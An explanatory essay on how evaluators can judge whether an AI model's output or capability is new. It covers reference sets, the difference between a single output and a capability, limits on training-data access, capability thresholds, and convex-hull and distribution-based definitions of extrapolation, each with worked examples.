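# How to Judge Whether an AI Capability Is New

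## What an evaluator means by new, and new compared with what

An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests what an AI model can do, usually around the time its developer releases it. Evaluators sometimes have to judge whether a model has produced a proof, design or program that did not exist before, or has repeated, recombined or looked up existing ones.

A thing is new compared with some body of earlier material or ability, which this section calls the reference set. The same proof can be new compared with one reference set and old compared with another, so two evaluators can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the proof is new. One evaluator may also be judging a single piece of work while the other is judging a lasting ability to produce such work.

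### How a language model gets its material

A language model computes how probable each possible next word or word-fragment is in any stretch of text. Repeating this step produces sentences, proofs and computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. They first collect and clean a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, a program feeds the text to the model, compares the model's predictions with what came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its "weights") to improve the predictions. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model.

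Developers may then post-train the base model on chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from checking whether the answer is correct. In practice, "base model" means the model as it was before whichever training an evaluator wants to judge.

Researchers treat the training text as a sample from the training distribution, a probability distribution that gives each possible text some chance of appearing. Nobody can write this distribution down, but for web text it is roughly the sort of thing people post, as filtered by the developer. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) describe the goal of training as learning the distribution, not just memorising the sample.

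A text can be missing from a model's training data and still be ordinary. A sentence about a dentist in Leeds moving a Tuesday appointment to 3:40 is probably in no training set, but no one would call it a discovery. McCoy and colleagues found that 74% of the sentences generated by Transformer-XL, an early model trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. Random nonsense would score even higher on this measure. Formal definitions of extrapolation, meaning the handling of cases outside the training data's reach, differ on whether the boundary is the convex hull of the data points (the smallest convex region containing them all) or the training distribution.

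### One output is not a capability

An output is a single text, proof or design, and a capability is a reliable ability to produce outputs of a given kind. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and take no position on whether models are agents.

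Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he correctly identifies one forgery, he might have guessed. They also imagine a more extreme case, a model named UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every word-fragment at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any text that a real model produces. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, its chance of producing one particular 20-fragment answer is tiny, about 1 in 10^94, but not zero. If a single correct output were enough for a capability, UNIFORM would have nearly every capability.

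One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Twenty successes in twenty independent attempts raise that lower limit to about 86%. This calculation assumes that the evaluator has seen every attempt, so a developer who ran a model a thousand times and published the best result has shown much less than that result suggests. King, the computer scientist who led the building of an early "robot scientist", likewise argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that one striking demonstration would not settle whether AI can do science of Nobel quality, and that the achievement should be repeatable on more than one problem.

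*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a problem. Below a tiny bound ε, success is practically impossible. Above a higher level δ, the problem belongs to the model's "feasible set", and the model has a stable ability to solve it. Lucky guesses come from the problems in between. The mathematics doesn't determine δ, so someone has to choose it. Harding and Sharadin think the right level depends on the capability. For some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern. This makes practical sense, because a success rate of one in a thousand is useless in a calculator but may be plenty for a user who can make a thousand attempts and easily recognise the one that worked.

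Reliable performance alone does not establish an ability either. Kevin might sort a hundred vases perfectly because he has already seen all of them with their labels. His score would then show that he can recognise those vases, but it would not be evidence that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues point out that a model that copies a coherent paragraph from its training set has learned how to copy, which is different from learning how to be coherent. Harding and Sharadin add that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase there is, it would seem fair to say that he can detect forgeries after all. Memorisation undermines a claim of ability only when the claim covers cases that were not memorised, so the evaluator has to say which cases the claim is about. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) accordingly defines a capability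 as something a model has over a stated set of inputs.

A model's failure can also mislead an evaluator, because a different prompt or sampling method often turns failure into success without any change to the model's weights. When an evaluator first sees a model do something, the model may already have had the ability and only needed a better prompt. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation, and it complicates comparisons between a model and its predecessor.

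### Four reference sets and one lemma

In an invented example, a mathematician in 1974 publishes a lemma, a small theorem used to prove larger ones, in the proceedings of a regional conference. Two libraries hold the volume, nobody has scanned it, and no later paper cites it. In 2026, a language model is asked whether the statement is true and produces a correct proof.

The training data does not include the 1974 paper, so the lemma is new to the model unless the same idea appears in the data under another name, perhaps as a textbook exercise. If the model can use a search engine, the evaluator would also have to read the search log. The evaluator must also choose whether a match means the exact wording, a paraphrase or the underlying idea, and fewer things count as new under a looser definition.

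**The human record.** The lemma is not new compared with everything people have worked out, because it is more than fifty years old. Writers on creativity similarly distinguish what is new to the person who thinks of it from what is new to history. King warns that a hypothesis is not novel merely because the evaluator has never met it, and wants evaluators to search papers, patents, databases and any other sources the model could use. Even a very long search cannot fully prove that a result is new, though a single earlier source can prove that it is old.

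The proof is still interesting. King treats rediscovery as some evidence of competence but poor evidence of creativity, chiefly because the answer may have been in the training data. In the invented case, the answer wasn't in the training data, so the model had to reach it some other way. Its proof is therefore stronger evidence of mathematical ability than a world first produced by lightly editing a training document.

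**The base or previous model.** Suppose an evaluator samples 1,000 attempts at the lemma from the model before reinforcement learning, and three succeed. The newer model succeeds in 600 of 1,000. By the test of reliable success, with δ at one half, training has created an ability, because the lemma has moved into the feasible set. It has not done so by the test of whether the base model could ever prove the lemma, since at a success rate of 0.3% the chance of at least one correct proof in 1,000 attempts is about 95%. Evaluators call the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k, and much of the argument about what reinforcement learning adds depends on the choice of k.

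The **counterfactual baseline** is what people could do without the model, usually with the tools of a stated year. If a graduate student with a good textbook and a 2023 search engine would prove the lemma in two days, the model has saved the student two days but made nothing newly possible. Someone who has never studied the subject might not have been able to prove it at all. A baseline therefore has to name the people and the time allowed as well as the tools. It also concerns what users can do with a model, which Harding and Sharadin separate from what the model itself can do. Whether the model reasoned or remembered makes little difference here, because a model that had memorised the 1974 paper word for word would help a novice just as much.

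So the lemma is new to the model, though people already knew it. Whether it is new relative to the base model depends on k, and it is new to some users but not others.

### Why outsiders usually cannot check the training data

Comparing a capability with the training data looks like the most mechanical of the four comparisons, but it requires access to that data so that an evaluator can search it. McCoy and colleagues had this access in 2021 for GPT-2, which they chose because it had the largest training set of any model they could study this way. Outsiders have had no such access for most leading models since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much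 its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

New laws have changed this less than one might expect. California and the European Union both require developers to publish summaries of their training data, as Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. The EU's template is a six-page form, and the accompanying text of the AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five such summaries by 12 January 2026, as reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Enforcement began in August 2026, and a later count on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page lists 80, with complaints about vagueness and gaps.

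Even a model summary would not help with the lemma, though, because it might disclose that the developer used scientific papers but not whether the 1974 paper was among them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documentation of a dataset from access to it, and divides access into three kinds: a yes-or-no answer about whether a given document is in the data, a look at part of the data, and possession of the whole. A yes-or-no answer would nearly settle the question about the 1974 paper. A paraphrase would still be a problem, since overlap between texts is a matter of degree.

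An evaluator can only unreliably infer from a model's outputs what was in its training data. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it on request, and that determined attempts at extraction recover only some of the training data. Failing to extract the lemma's original proof would therefore be weak evidence that the proof was not in the training data. Developers hold the data and can check it directly, but the public then has to take their word for the result.

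### What depends on the answer

Whether a capability is new matters for safety as well as credit, because developers have tied safety measures to what their models can do. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model requires specified safeguards, such as tighter security around its weights or restrictions on who may use it and for what. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, which commonly include such thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the measures are voluntary.

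Thresholds appeal to companies because safeguards slow releases and block some legitimate users along with the dangerous ones. Imposing every safeguard on a weak model adds little safety, while waiting for proof of harm may mean waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A company that sets a threshold is trying to avoid the dilemma by deciding what evidence will be enough, before a finished model and a launch date make the decision harder.

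Some thresholds mention novelty explicitly, and others depend on it because they compare a model with existing tools. If an evaluator mistakes recall for a new capability, the company restricts a model that adds nothing to what a library already offers, and researchers lose a useful tool. If the evaluator dismisses a real capability as recall, the company releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The second mistake is generally worse and harder to undo, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did so in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The worry was that novices could do things with the models that they could not do before, even if all the information the models provided was already in the human record.

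The choice of reference set can produce either mistake even when everyone reads the test correctly. To take a harmless example, suppose a company commits to restricting a model once it "can prove new lemmas", and the model then reliably proves lemmas like the one from 1974. The model meets the condition if "new" means absent from its training data, but not if it means absent from the human record. If the commitment does not name the reference set, the company can pick one after seeing the results.

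## Extrapolation as leaving the convex hull of the training data

Any example that numbers can describe is a point in space, with one coordinate for each number. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, has 784 coordinates. The training data is then a set of points, and one way to decide whether a new case lies beyond the data is to draw a boundary around them. The usual boundary is the edge of the convex hull. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them all. Under this definition, a model interpolates when it handles a case inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates when the case is outside.

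The definition is exact and a computer can apply it. But when there are many coordinates, nearly every new case falls outside the hull, including cases that models handle easily.

### The test for membership

The hull consists of all the weighted averages of the training points, using weights that are never negative and add up to one. To test a new point z against training points x₁, …, xₙ, one looks for weights w₁, …, wₙ such that

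w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = z,  w₁ + … + wₙ = 1,  and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

If such weights exist, z is inside the hull. Otherwise it is outside.

Suppose there are three training points, A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4), and a new point P = (1, 1). Only B contributes to the first coordinate, so 4 times B's weight must equal 1, which makes its weight 1/4. C's weight is 1/4 for the same reason, and since the weights must add up to 1, A's weight is 1/2. No weight is negative, so P is inside the hull. For Q = (3, 2), the same steps give B a weight of 3/4 and C a weight of 1/2. A would then need a weight of −1/4, so Q is outside. A dividing line also proves that Q is outside, because the two coordinates add up to 4 or less at every training point but to 5 at Q. Such a line exists for any point outside the hull, though in higher dimensions it is a flat surface.

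With thousands of training points there are usually either many solutions or none. Finding one is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer searches for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, write the hull test this way and note that it is fast even when listing all the faces of the hull would be impractical. They also point out that the test is useless when there are more coordinates than training points, because the hull is then flat, like a paper triangle in a room, and a new point will almost never land exactly on it.

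### How many training points it takes to fill a space

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, set out to refute the belief that neural networks work well because they interpolate. They begin with a theorem, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi, about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, a new point almost certainly lies inside the convex hull of the sample if the sample has more than 2^(d/2)/d points, and almost certainly outside if it has fewer. The threshold is about 51 points for 20 dimensions, 671,000 for 50 and 1.1 × 10^13 for 100.

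These figures are much too low, because the original theorem from 1988 is about a different question, the sample size at which some point of the sample first falls inside the hull of the others. That size is about 2^(d/2), to within a factor of a power of d. A new point is probably inside the hull only if the hull fills most of the ball, and a short argument shows that 51 points cannot do this in 20 dimensions. The line from the centre to each sample point is the diameter of a smaller ball, and these smaller balls together always cover the hull. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball, so it has at most 1/2^d of the volume. Fifty-one of them cover at most 51/2^20 of the large ball, or about 0.005%.

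Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, give the thresholds that do apply to a new point. In d dimensions, the hull needs roughly d^(d/2) points to fill most of a ball, a result they attribute to Pivovarov, and about 2.14^d points to fill most of a cube. Both thresholds are exact only as d approaches infinity, so the numbers below are rough orders of magnitude.

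| Dimensions | Formula in Balestriero and colleagues | Filling a cube | Filling a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 4 million | 10^13 |
| 50 | 671,000 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^42 |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 10^33 | 10^100 |

The correction strengthens their conclusion, since filling the space takes even more data than they thought. The problem also extends beyond balls and cubes. According to *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020), the number of samples must grow at least exponentially with the dimension for a broad family of distributions.

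### Why a curved surface does not help

Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to have similar colours, and most combinations of pixel values look like static, so real images are not spread evenly through a ball. Many researchers think that realistic images lie on or near a curved surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. One might hope that only the dimension of this surface matters.

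A new point can be outside the convex hull of the training data even when the data has few intrinsic dimensions. A circle, for example, lies in a two-dimensional plane but is itself one-dimensional, because one number, the angle, specifies any point on it. Suppose the training points are at 0° and 90° on a circle of radius one, so their coordinates are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A new point at 45° has coordinates of about (0.71, 0.71). The coordinates of any weighted average of the training points add up to 1, but those of the new point add up to about 1.41, so it is outside the hull. More training points would not change this unless one were at exactly 45°, because no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it.

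If the training data lie on a straight line, a new point on that line is inside the hull as long as there is a training point on each side of it, even if the line runs through a space of a thousand dimensions. Averages of points in a flat space stay in that space, whereas averages of points on a curved surface usually leave the surface. The relevant dimension is therefore that of the smallest flat space containing all the data.

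Balestriero and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. When they kept random data within a four-dimensional flat space, enlarging the surrounding space did not change the number of samples required. When they placed the data on a one-dimensional path that bent through more and more dimensions, the number required grew exponentially.

### The tests on images

Balestriero and colleagues then used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs, with 150,528 coordinates each). They reduced the number of coordinates, either by keeping only a patch from the centre of each image or by blurring and shrinking the whole image. For each collection, they counted how many images from the separate test set fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as they added coordinates and was negligible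 long before they reached full images.

A neural network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, before classifying it. New images that fall outside the hull when represented as pixels might fall inside it when represented as embeddings. To check, Balestriero and colleagues took 512-number embeddings from ResNet18, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of the numbers at random. The table gives the average percentage of test images inside the hull.

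| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Using all 512 numbers could only lower these percentages. If a point is a weighted average of other points in every coordinate, the same weights still work after you drop some coordinates. A point inside the hull therefore stays inside when you drop coordinates, and a point outside may move in.

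An untrained ResNet18 gave almost the same results on ImageNet: 91%, 30% and 3%. So the percentages seem to depend mostly on how many numbers one looks at and very little on what the network has learned.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that networks in everyday use are almost always extrapolating, and that whether a case lies inside the convex hull of the training data is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle it. They call for better geometric definitions of extrapolation, but do not claim that the networks are doing anything remarkable.

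The hull may still be informative when there are few coordinates and plenty of data. Barbiero and colleagues studied 109 public datasets, some with as few as two coordinates, and argue that knowing whether a point is inside or outside the hull helps in judging how far to trust a model's prediction. But they also note that this distinction can mislead, because a point just outside the hull and close to many training points may be easier to predict than a point inside it with hardly any training data nearby.

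### How far outside, and in which space

Checking whether a point lies outside the convex hull doesn't show how far outside it is. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) measured that distance and found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the hull of its training set. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull. That is roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter (13,621) and less than the average distance between two training images (4,838). Test images with shuffled pixels and images made of random pixels lay much farther from the hull.

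Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation. The distance is too large to be noise, since moving a test image to the nearest point of the hull visibly altered the object in it. But he distinguishes moderate extrapolation from leaving the scope of the training data, as a shoe classifier would if given liver scans. When people ask whether a model has done something new, they usually mean something closer to the second case, which the hull test does not separate from the first.

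Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometric result but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. He trained networks to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and examined the last hidden layer, the 128 numbers that each network computes just before choosing a category. He then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and reconstruct the originals from them. Four or eight numbers were enough for the classifier to work about as well as before. In the space of those few numbers, almost all the test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

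This result, the table above, and Yousefzadeh's finding that every CIFAR-10 test image was outside the hull in a 64-number layer of a trained network can all be true, because whether a point is inside the hull depends on the coordinates used. On the circle, the point at 45° is outside the hull of the points at 0° and 90° in the plane, but inside it if only the angle is recorded, since 45 is halfway between 0 and 90. Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder does something similar to the 128-number layer, flattening a curved surface and measuring positions along it. Picking 30 coordinates at random, as Balestriero and colleagues did, leaves the surface curved.

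The percentages barely conflict. When each image is represented by 4 or 8 numbers, nearly all test images are inside the hull. With 10 numbers about nine in ten are inside, with 16 about half, with 20 about a quarter on ImageNet, and with 30 almost none. The figures for 4, 8 and 16 come from Bonnasse-Gahot and the rest from Balestriero and colleagues, who used different networks and partly different images, so the smooth decline is only tentative evidence that the disagreement is about which space to measure in. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also says that both accounts are probably right, in that most predictions are outside the hull yet close to interpolation along the curved surface.

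Bonnasse-Gahot has good reason to prefer the smaller space, because the classifier hardly needs anything else. But sorting images into ten categories requires little information. A language model needs far more, and summarizing its internal state in eight numbers would probably lose most of what it uses to write the next sentence. He limits his conclusion to the simple networks he studied.

He also asked whether being inside the hull matters. With 16 numbers per image, about half the test images were inside, so he could compare the two groups. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor than hull membership of whether the network would classify an image correctly. The network tended to do well on images outside the hull but close to the training data, and badly on images inside the hull but far from any training example. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reports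 something similar for a program-writing transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It occasionally solves tasks outside its training range when the training set contained a very similar task. Results like these are a reason to define extrapolation by distance or probability instead of hull membership.

### Applying the test to text

Whether a text lies outside the convex hull of the training data depends on the embedding used to give it coordinates, and some embeddings settle the answer in advance. One crude embedding has a coordinate for every combination of word and position, set to 1 if the word is in that position and 0 if not. Every text is then a corner of a many-dimensional cube. A corner is never a weighted average of other corners, so every text that is not in the training data word for word counts as extrapolation.

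Modern embeddings can have the same problem. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) uses an OpenAI embedding model that turns each text into 1,536 numbers, scaled so that every text lies at distance one from the origin. All texts are then on a sphere, where, as on the circle, no point is a weighted average of other points. A new text is therefore outside the hull unless its embedding is identical to that of a training text. The lemma from 1974 and the sentence about the dentist in Leeds would both be outside if they were missing from the training data. Compressing the embeddings to a few dimensions, as the study does for its statistical tests, can bring both inside.

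Two sensible embeddings can give different measures of how spread out a set of texts is. *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a tool for measuring variety in a dataset, compares essays by people and by language models on the same topics. In an embedding designed to capture meaning, the average distance between two essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. In an embedding designed to capture style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The researchers did not compute hulls, but the training data's hull would also depend on the embedding.

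No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether a language model's outputs lie inside the hull of its training text. *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) probably comes closest, in a study of machine translation from English to Zulu. It reduced sentence embeddings to two dimensions, then drew one hull around four randomly chosen English sentences and another around their human translations. Some English sentences inside the first hull had machine translations inside the second, and some did not. This method may help in choosing synthetic training data, but a hull around four sentences in two dimensions does not show whether a translation is new.

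The idea is still in use. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue that language models cannot generate valid scientific data for tasks beyond a certain horizon. A task can lie beyond it in three ways, one of which is by requiring extrapolation outside the hull of the training data. They compared measurements from a real electrical circuit with data from programs that a language model had written to simulate it. The simulated voltage, current and resistance agreed with each other almost perfectly, which measurements from real instruments never do, and giving the model the full experimental procedure did not fix the problem.

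The failure is informative about that model and that task, but the hull does little to explain it. Kimuya and colleagues place the ordinary form of Ohm's law inside the hull because it is common in textbooks, and their modified version outside because it combines ideas that rarely appear together. This argument is about familiarity, and it doesn't specify the coordinates needed to check whether a task is a weighted average of training examples. In a typical embedding with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every new task would be outside the hull, including many that language models do well.

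Being outside the hull is no sign of quality either. A random string of characters is outside in both of the text representations above, and Yousefzadeh's random images were much farther out than real photographs, so scoring outputs by their distance from the hull would favor noise even more. In *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, Cao (2025) says that a chatbot extrapolates when it invents a plausible reference to a nonexistent article, and that the same capacity lets it write a new poem. That may be a fair description of how the text came about, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model has found something new still needs another test to separate the poem from the false reference.

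The convex hull test also doesn't measure difficulty. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict how a row of black and white cells changes over time. In the simplest version, each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which gives eight possible patterns. Gray hid the correct answer for one pattern throughout training, but a wrong guess about it would cause errors in later predictions that the training did check. Treated as points, the eight patterns are the corners of a cube, so the hidden one is outside the convex hull of the other seven. Under the rule Gray used, changing any one cell reversed the answer. Gray proved that this makes several standard methods of predicting from similar cases get the hidden pattern wrong. In a set of 60 longer training runs, the transformers recovered the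 right answer in 47.

This is good evidence that a transformer can work out a rule without seeing all its cases. But the evidence comes from the choice of rule, not from the hidden pattern being outside the hull. The pattern would be just as far outside if the rule were "always turn white", which almost any method would infer.

The convex hull test can also classify a real discovery as interpolation, and this error may matter more to someone looking for discoveries. Suppose a dataset describes metals by their composition and includes pure copper and pure tin. Bronze that is 88% copper and 12% tin is harder than either metal, but its composition is a weighted average of theirs, so it would be inside the hull even if nobody had ever made it. If the dataset included every pure element, no alloy would count as extrapolation, however surprising or useful it was.

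## Extrapolation as leaving the training distribution

If a dataset contains only pure metals, bronze lies inside its convex hull, but nobody drawing examples from that dataset would ever draw bronze. Definitions based on probability can therefore count bronze as extrapolation. Depending on the definition, a case is extrapolation if it has zero probability under the training distribution, if it has very low probability, or if it lies more than a set distance from every training item. Since the training distribution is unknown, anyone who uses such a definition has to substitute something computable, and the choice of substitute can determine whether a case counts as extrapolation.

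### Outside the support

In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a model as extrapolating when it has to label an item outside the support of its training distribution. The support is the set of items to which the distribution gives more than zero probability.

For text, the training set itself can serve as a computable stand-in for the support. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to a statement absent from its training data, and they define its innovation rate as the total probability it gives to such statements. A developer can estimate the rate by generating a few thousand outputs and searching the training data for each one. But a finite training set leaves out nearly every possible sentence, and this definition counts everything except word-for-word copying as innovation, including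 the sentence about the dentist in Leeds and a training sentence with one comma removed.

Another stand-in is the model's own distribution, since developers train the model to approximate the training distribution. This fails in the opposite way, because normally nothing is outside the support. A language model normally gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a probability above zero, so every string has some chance of appearing, even random characters or a proof that no one has found yet. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call this a common property of language models. Developers can make some strings impossible by having the sampling program discard the least likely tokens, but then what counts as new depends on a setting that anyone can change.

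Even with a perfect description of the support, an item can fall outside it and still be familiar in every way that matters. Kong and colleagues give the example of someone who has only seen cows in pastures and then sees one on a beach. They divide the hidden causes of an image into those that determine the label, such as the species, and those that do not, such as the background. They prove that if only a limited part of the image changes, a model can in principle still identify the animal however extreme the change, even if the cow is on the moon. If every pixel may change, as with a new camera angle, the new image has to stay fairly close to the training data. If the change also alters what makes the animal a cow, extrapolation is impossible. Knowing only that an image is outside the support is therefore not enough for an evaluator to tell whether it was hard to label.

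### Low probability

One could treat extrapolation as a matter of degree by asking how probable a case is under the training distribution. For data described by continuous numbers, this means measuring density, or probability per unit of volume, and a case would count as extrapolation if the density there were low. This method works well in two dimensions but badly in high dimensions.

Suppose each data point consists of 100 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at distance r from the origin is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin, where all 100 numbers are zero. At distance 10, the density is lower by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Yet nearly all samples lie close to distance 10. Each squared number averages 1, so the squared distance averages 100.

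The density falls quickly with distance, but the amount of space grows even faster at first. A thin shell at distance r has a volume proportional to r^99, so the share of samples in it is proportional to r^99 × e^(−r²/2), which is largest at r = √99, about 9.95. Around 95% of samples lie between 8.6 and 11.4, and fewer than one in ten trillion lie within 5 of the origin. Someone who flagged only low-density points would accept the origin as the most ordinary point, although samples almost never fall near it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) gives an example with images, in which samples from a bell-curve distribution centred on a plain grey picture never resemble the grey picture.

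The same thing happens with sequences. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. It is about 10^11 times as probable as any particular sequence with 70 heads, but there are so many sequences with around 70 heads that 100 flips nearly always produce one of them.

Researchers have tried to repair the definition by looking for typical points instead of dense ones. A point is typical if the negative logarithm of its density is close to the average for the distribution. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) explains that in the bell-curve case, this test correctly rejects the origin and accepts points near distance 10. But the test also accepts the point whose first number is 10 and whose other 99 numbers are 0, because it has the same density as an ordinary sample, even though a value ten standard deviations from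 the mean is a strong sign of an anomaly. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that typicality is hard to extend beyond simple distributions, and that no one had yet found a general way to use it to judge single items.

Density also depends on the choice of coordinates. If squares have sides spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres, all sizes are equally dense when measured by side length. But when the same squares are measured by area, half fall between 0 and 1 square metre and the other half are spread between 1 and 4, so large squares look three times as rare. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls density-based detection "inherently space-dependent" for this reason.

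Text is made of discrete symbols, so its probability doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates, but it does depend on length. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a long, dull letter can be less probable than a short, startling sentence. Dividing the log probability by length helps, though an unusual surname can still lower the average as much as an unusual idea. Image researchers have a similar problem. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some of them attribute the failures of likelihood to low-level features, which differ little between datasets and outweigh the content of the picture.

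### Distance from the nearest training item

An evaluator can measure how far a case is from the closest item in the training data instead of estimating density. In Bonnasse-Gahot's image experiments, this distance predicted a network's mistakes better than the convex hull did. The method requires a distance measure and a cut-off beyond which a case counts as new.

A simple measure for text is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. "The scan shows no tumour" and "The scan shows a tumour" differ in one position but mean opposite things. Adding "Today" to the front of either sentence shifts every word by one position, which produces a large distance but changes the meaning almost not at all. Distances between embeddings avoid some of these problems, but the result depends on whether the embedding captures meaning or style.

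The cut-off is also a matter of choice. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) treats a 200-base DNA sequence as unique if no other training sequence overlaps with it on more than 150 bases. With a limit of 140, fewer sequences would count as unique. The 150-base limit is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but no fact about DNA dictates it.

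### Extrapolation uncertainty

Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, do without a cut-off by describing how uncertainty grows with distance. They start with a class of models, for instance all the models one could get by changing the weights of a given network. They consider every pair of models in the class that make identical predictions on all the training prefixes, a prefix being the text up to the next token. They then look at prefixes within distance r of the training data and find the largest disagreement between two such models:

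U(r) = the largest value of TV(P(· | x), Q(· | x)),

where x ranges over all prefixes within distance r, and P and Q over all pairs of models that agree on the training data. TV is the total variation distance between two sets of predictions. It is 0 if the predictions are the same and 1 if they have no overlap.

This extrapolation uncertainty is zero at r = 0 and never falls as r increases. If it is zero at every distance, Cen and colleagues call the class "extrapolable". For example, if the class contains only straight lines, two training points determine the whole line, so the uncertainty stays at zero however far the line extends. If any curve is allowed, two curves can pass through both points and diverge immediately afterwards.

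So U(r) measures whether the training data and the restrictions built into the class determine what the model will predict, not whether the prediction is right. A class with only one model has zero uncertainty everywhere, even if that model answers every new question incorrectly.

Cen and colleagues' method has a similar loophole. They randomly alter each prefix, for example by inserting synonyms, during both training and use. They prove that the class becomes extrapolable if the altered versions of any new prefix have the same distribution as the altered versions of some training prefix. Replacing the user's text with random words would fully meet this condition.

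Their actual alterations are milder and seem to help. They trained a small model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text and scored how closely its writing resembled human writing, with higher scores meaning a closer match. On general web text, the score rose from 0.44 with standard training to 0.56 with altered prefixes. On stories from a Reddit forum, it rose from 0.11 to 0.13, which is within the margin of error. An evaluator could use results like these to judge how well a model handles unfamiliar text, but they are weak evidence of whether it has produced anything new.

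### Tasks within reach of known tasks

Other recent definitions apply to tasks instead of texts. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, call a new task reachable if it results from applying a known transformation to a known task. The transformation and the known task must each appear in the training data, but never together.

Their example is predicting the path of a cannon shot. The training data contains shots at speeds from 30 to 60, and hitting the target requires a speed of 65. A network that predicts the path directly from the speed makes errors above 60. But the training data also contains many pairs of shots whose speeds differ by 5, so a network can learn how adding 5 changes the path and apply that change to the shot at 60. Both the starting shot and the change are within the training range, even though a speed of 65 is not.

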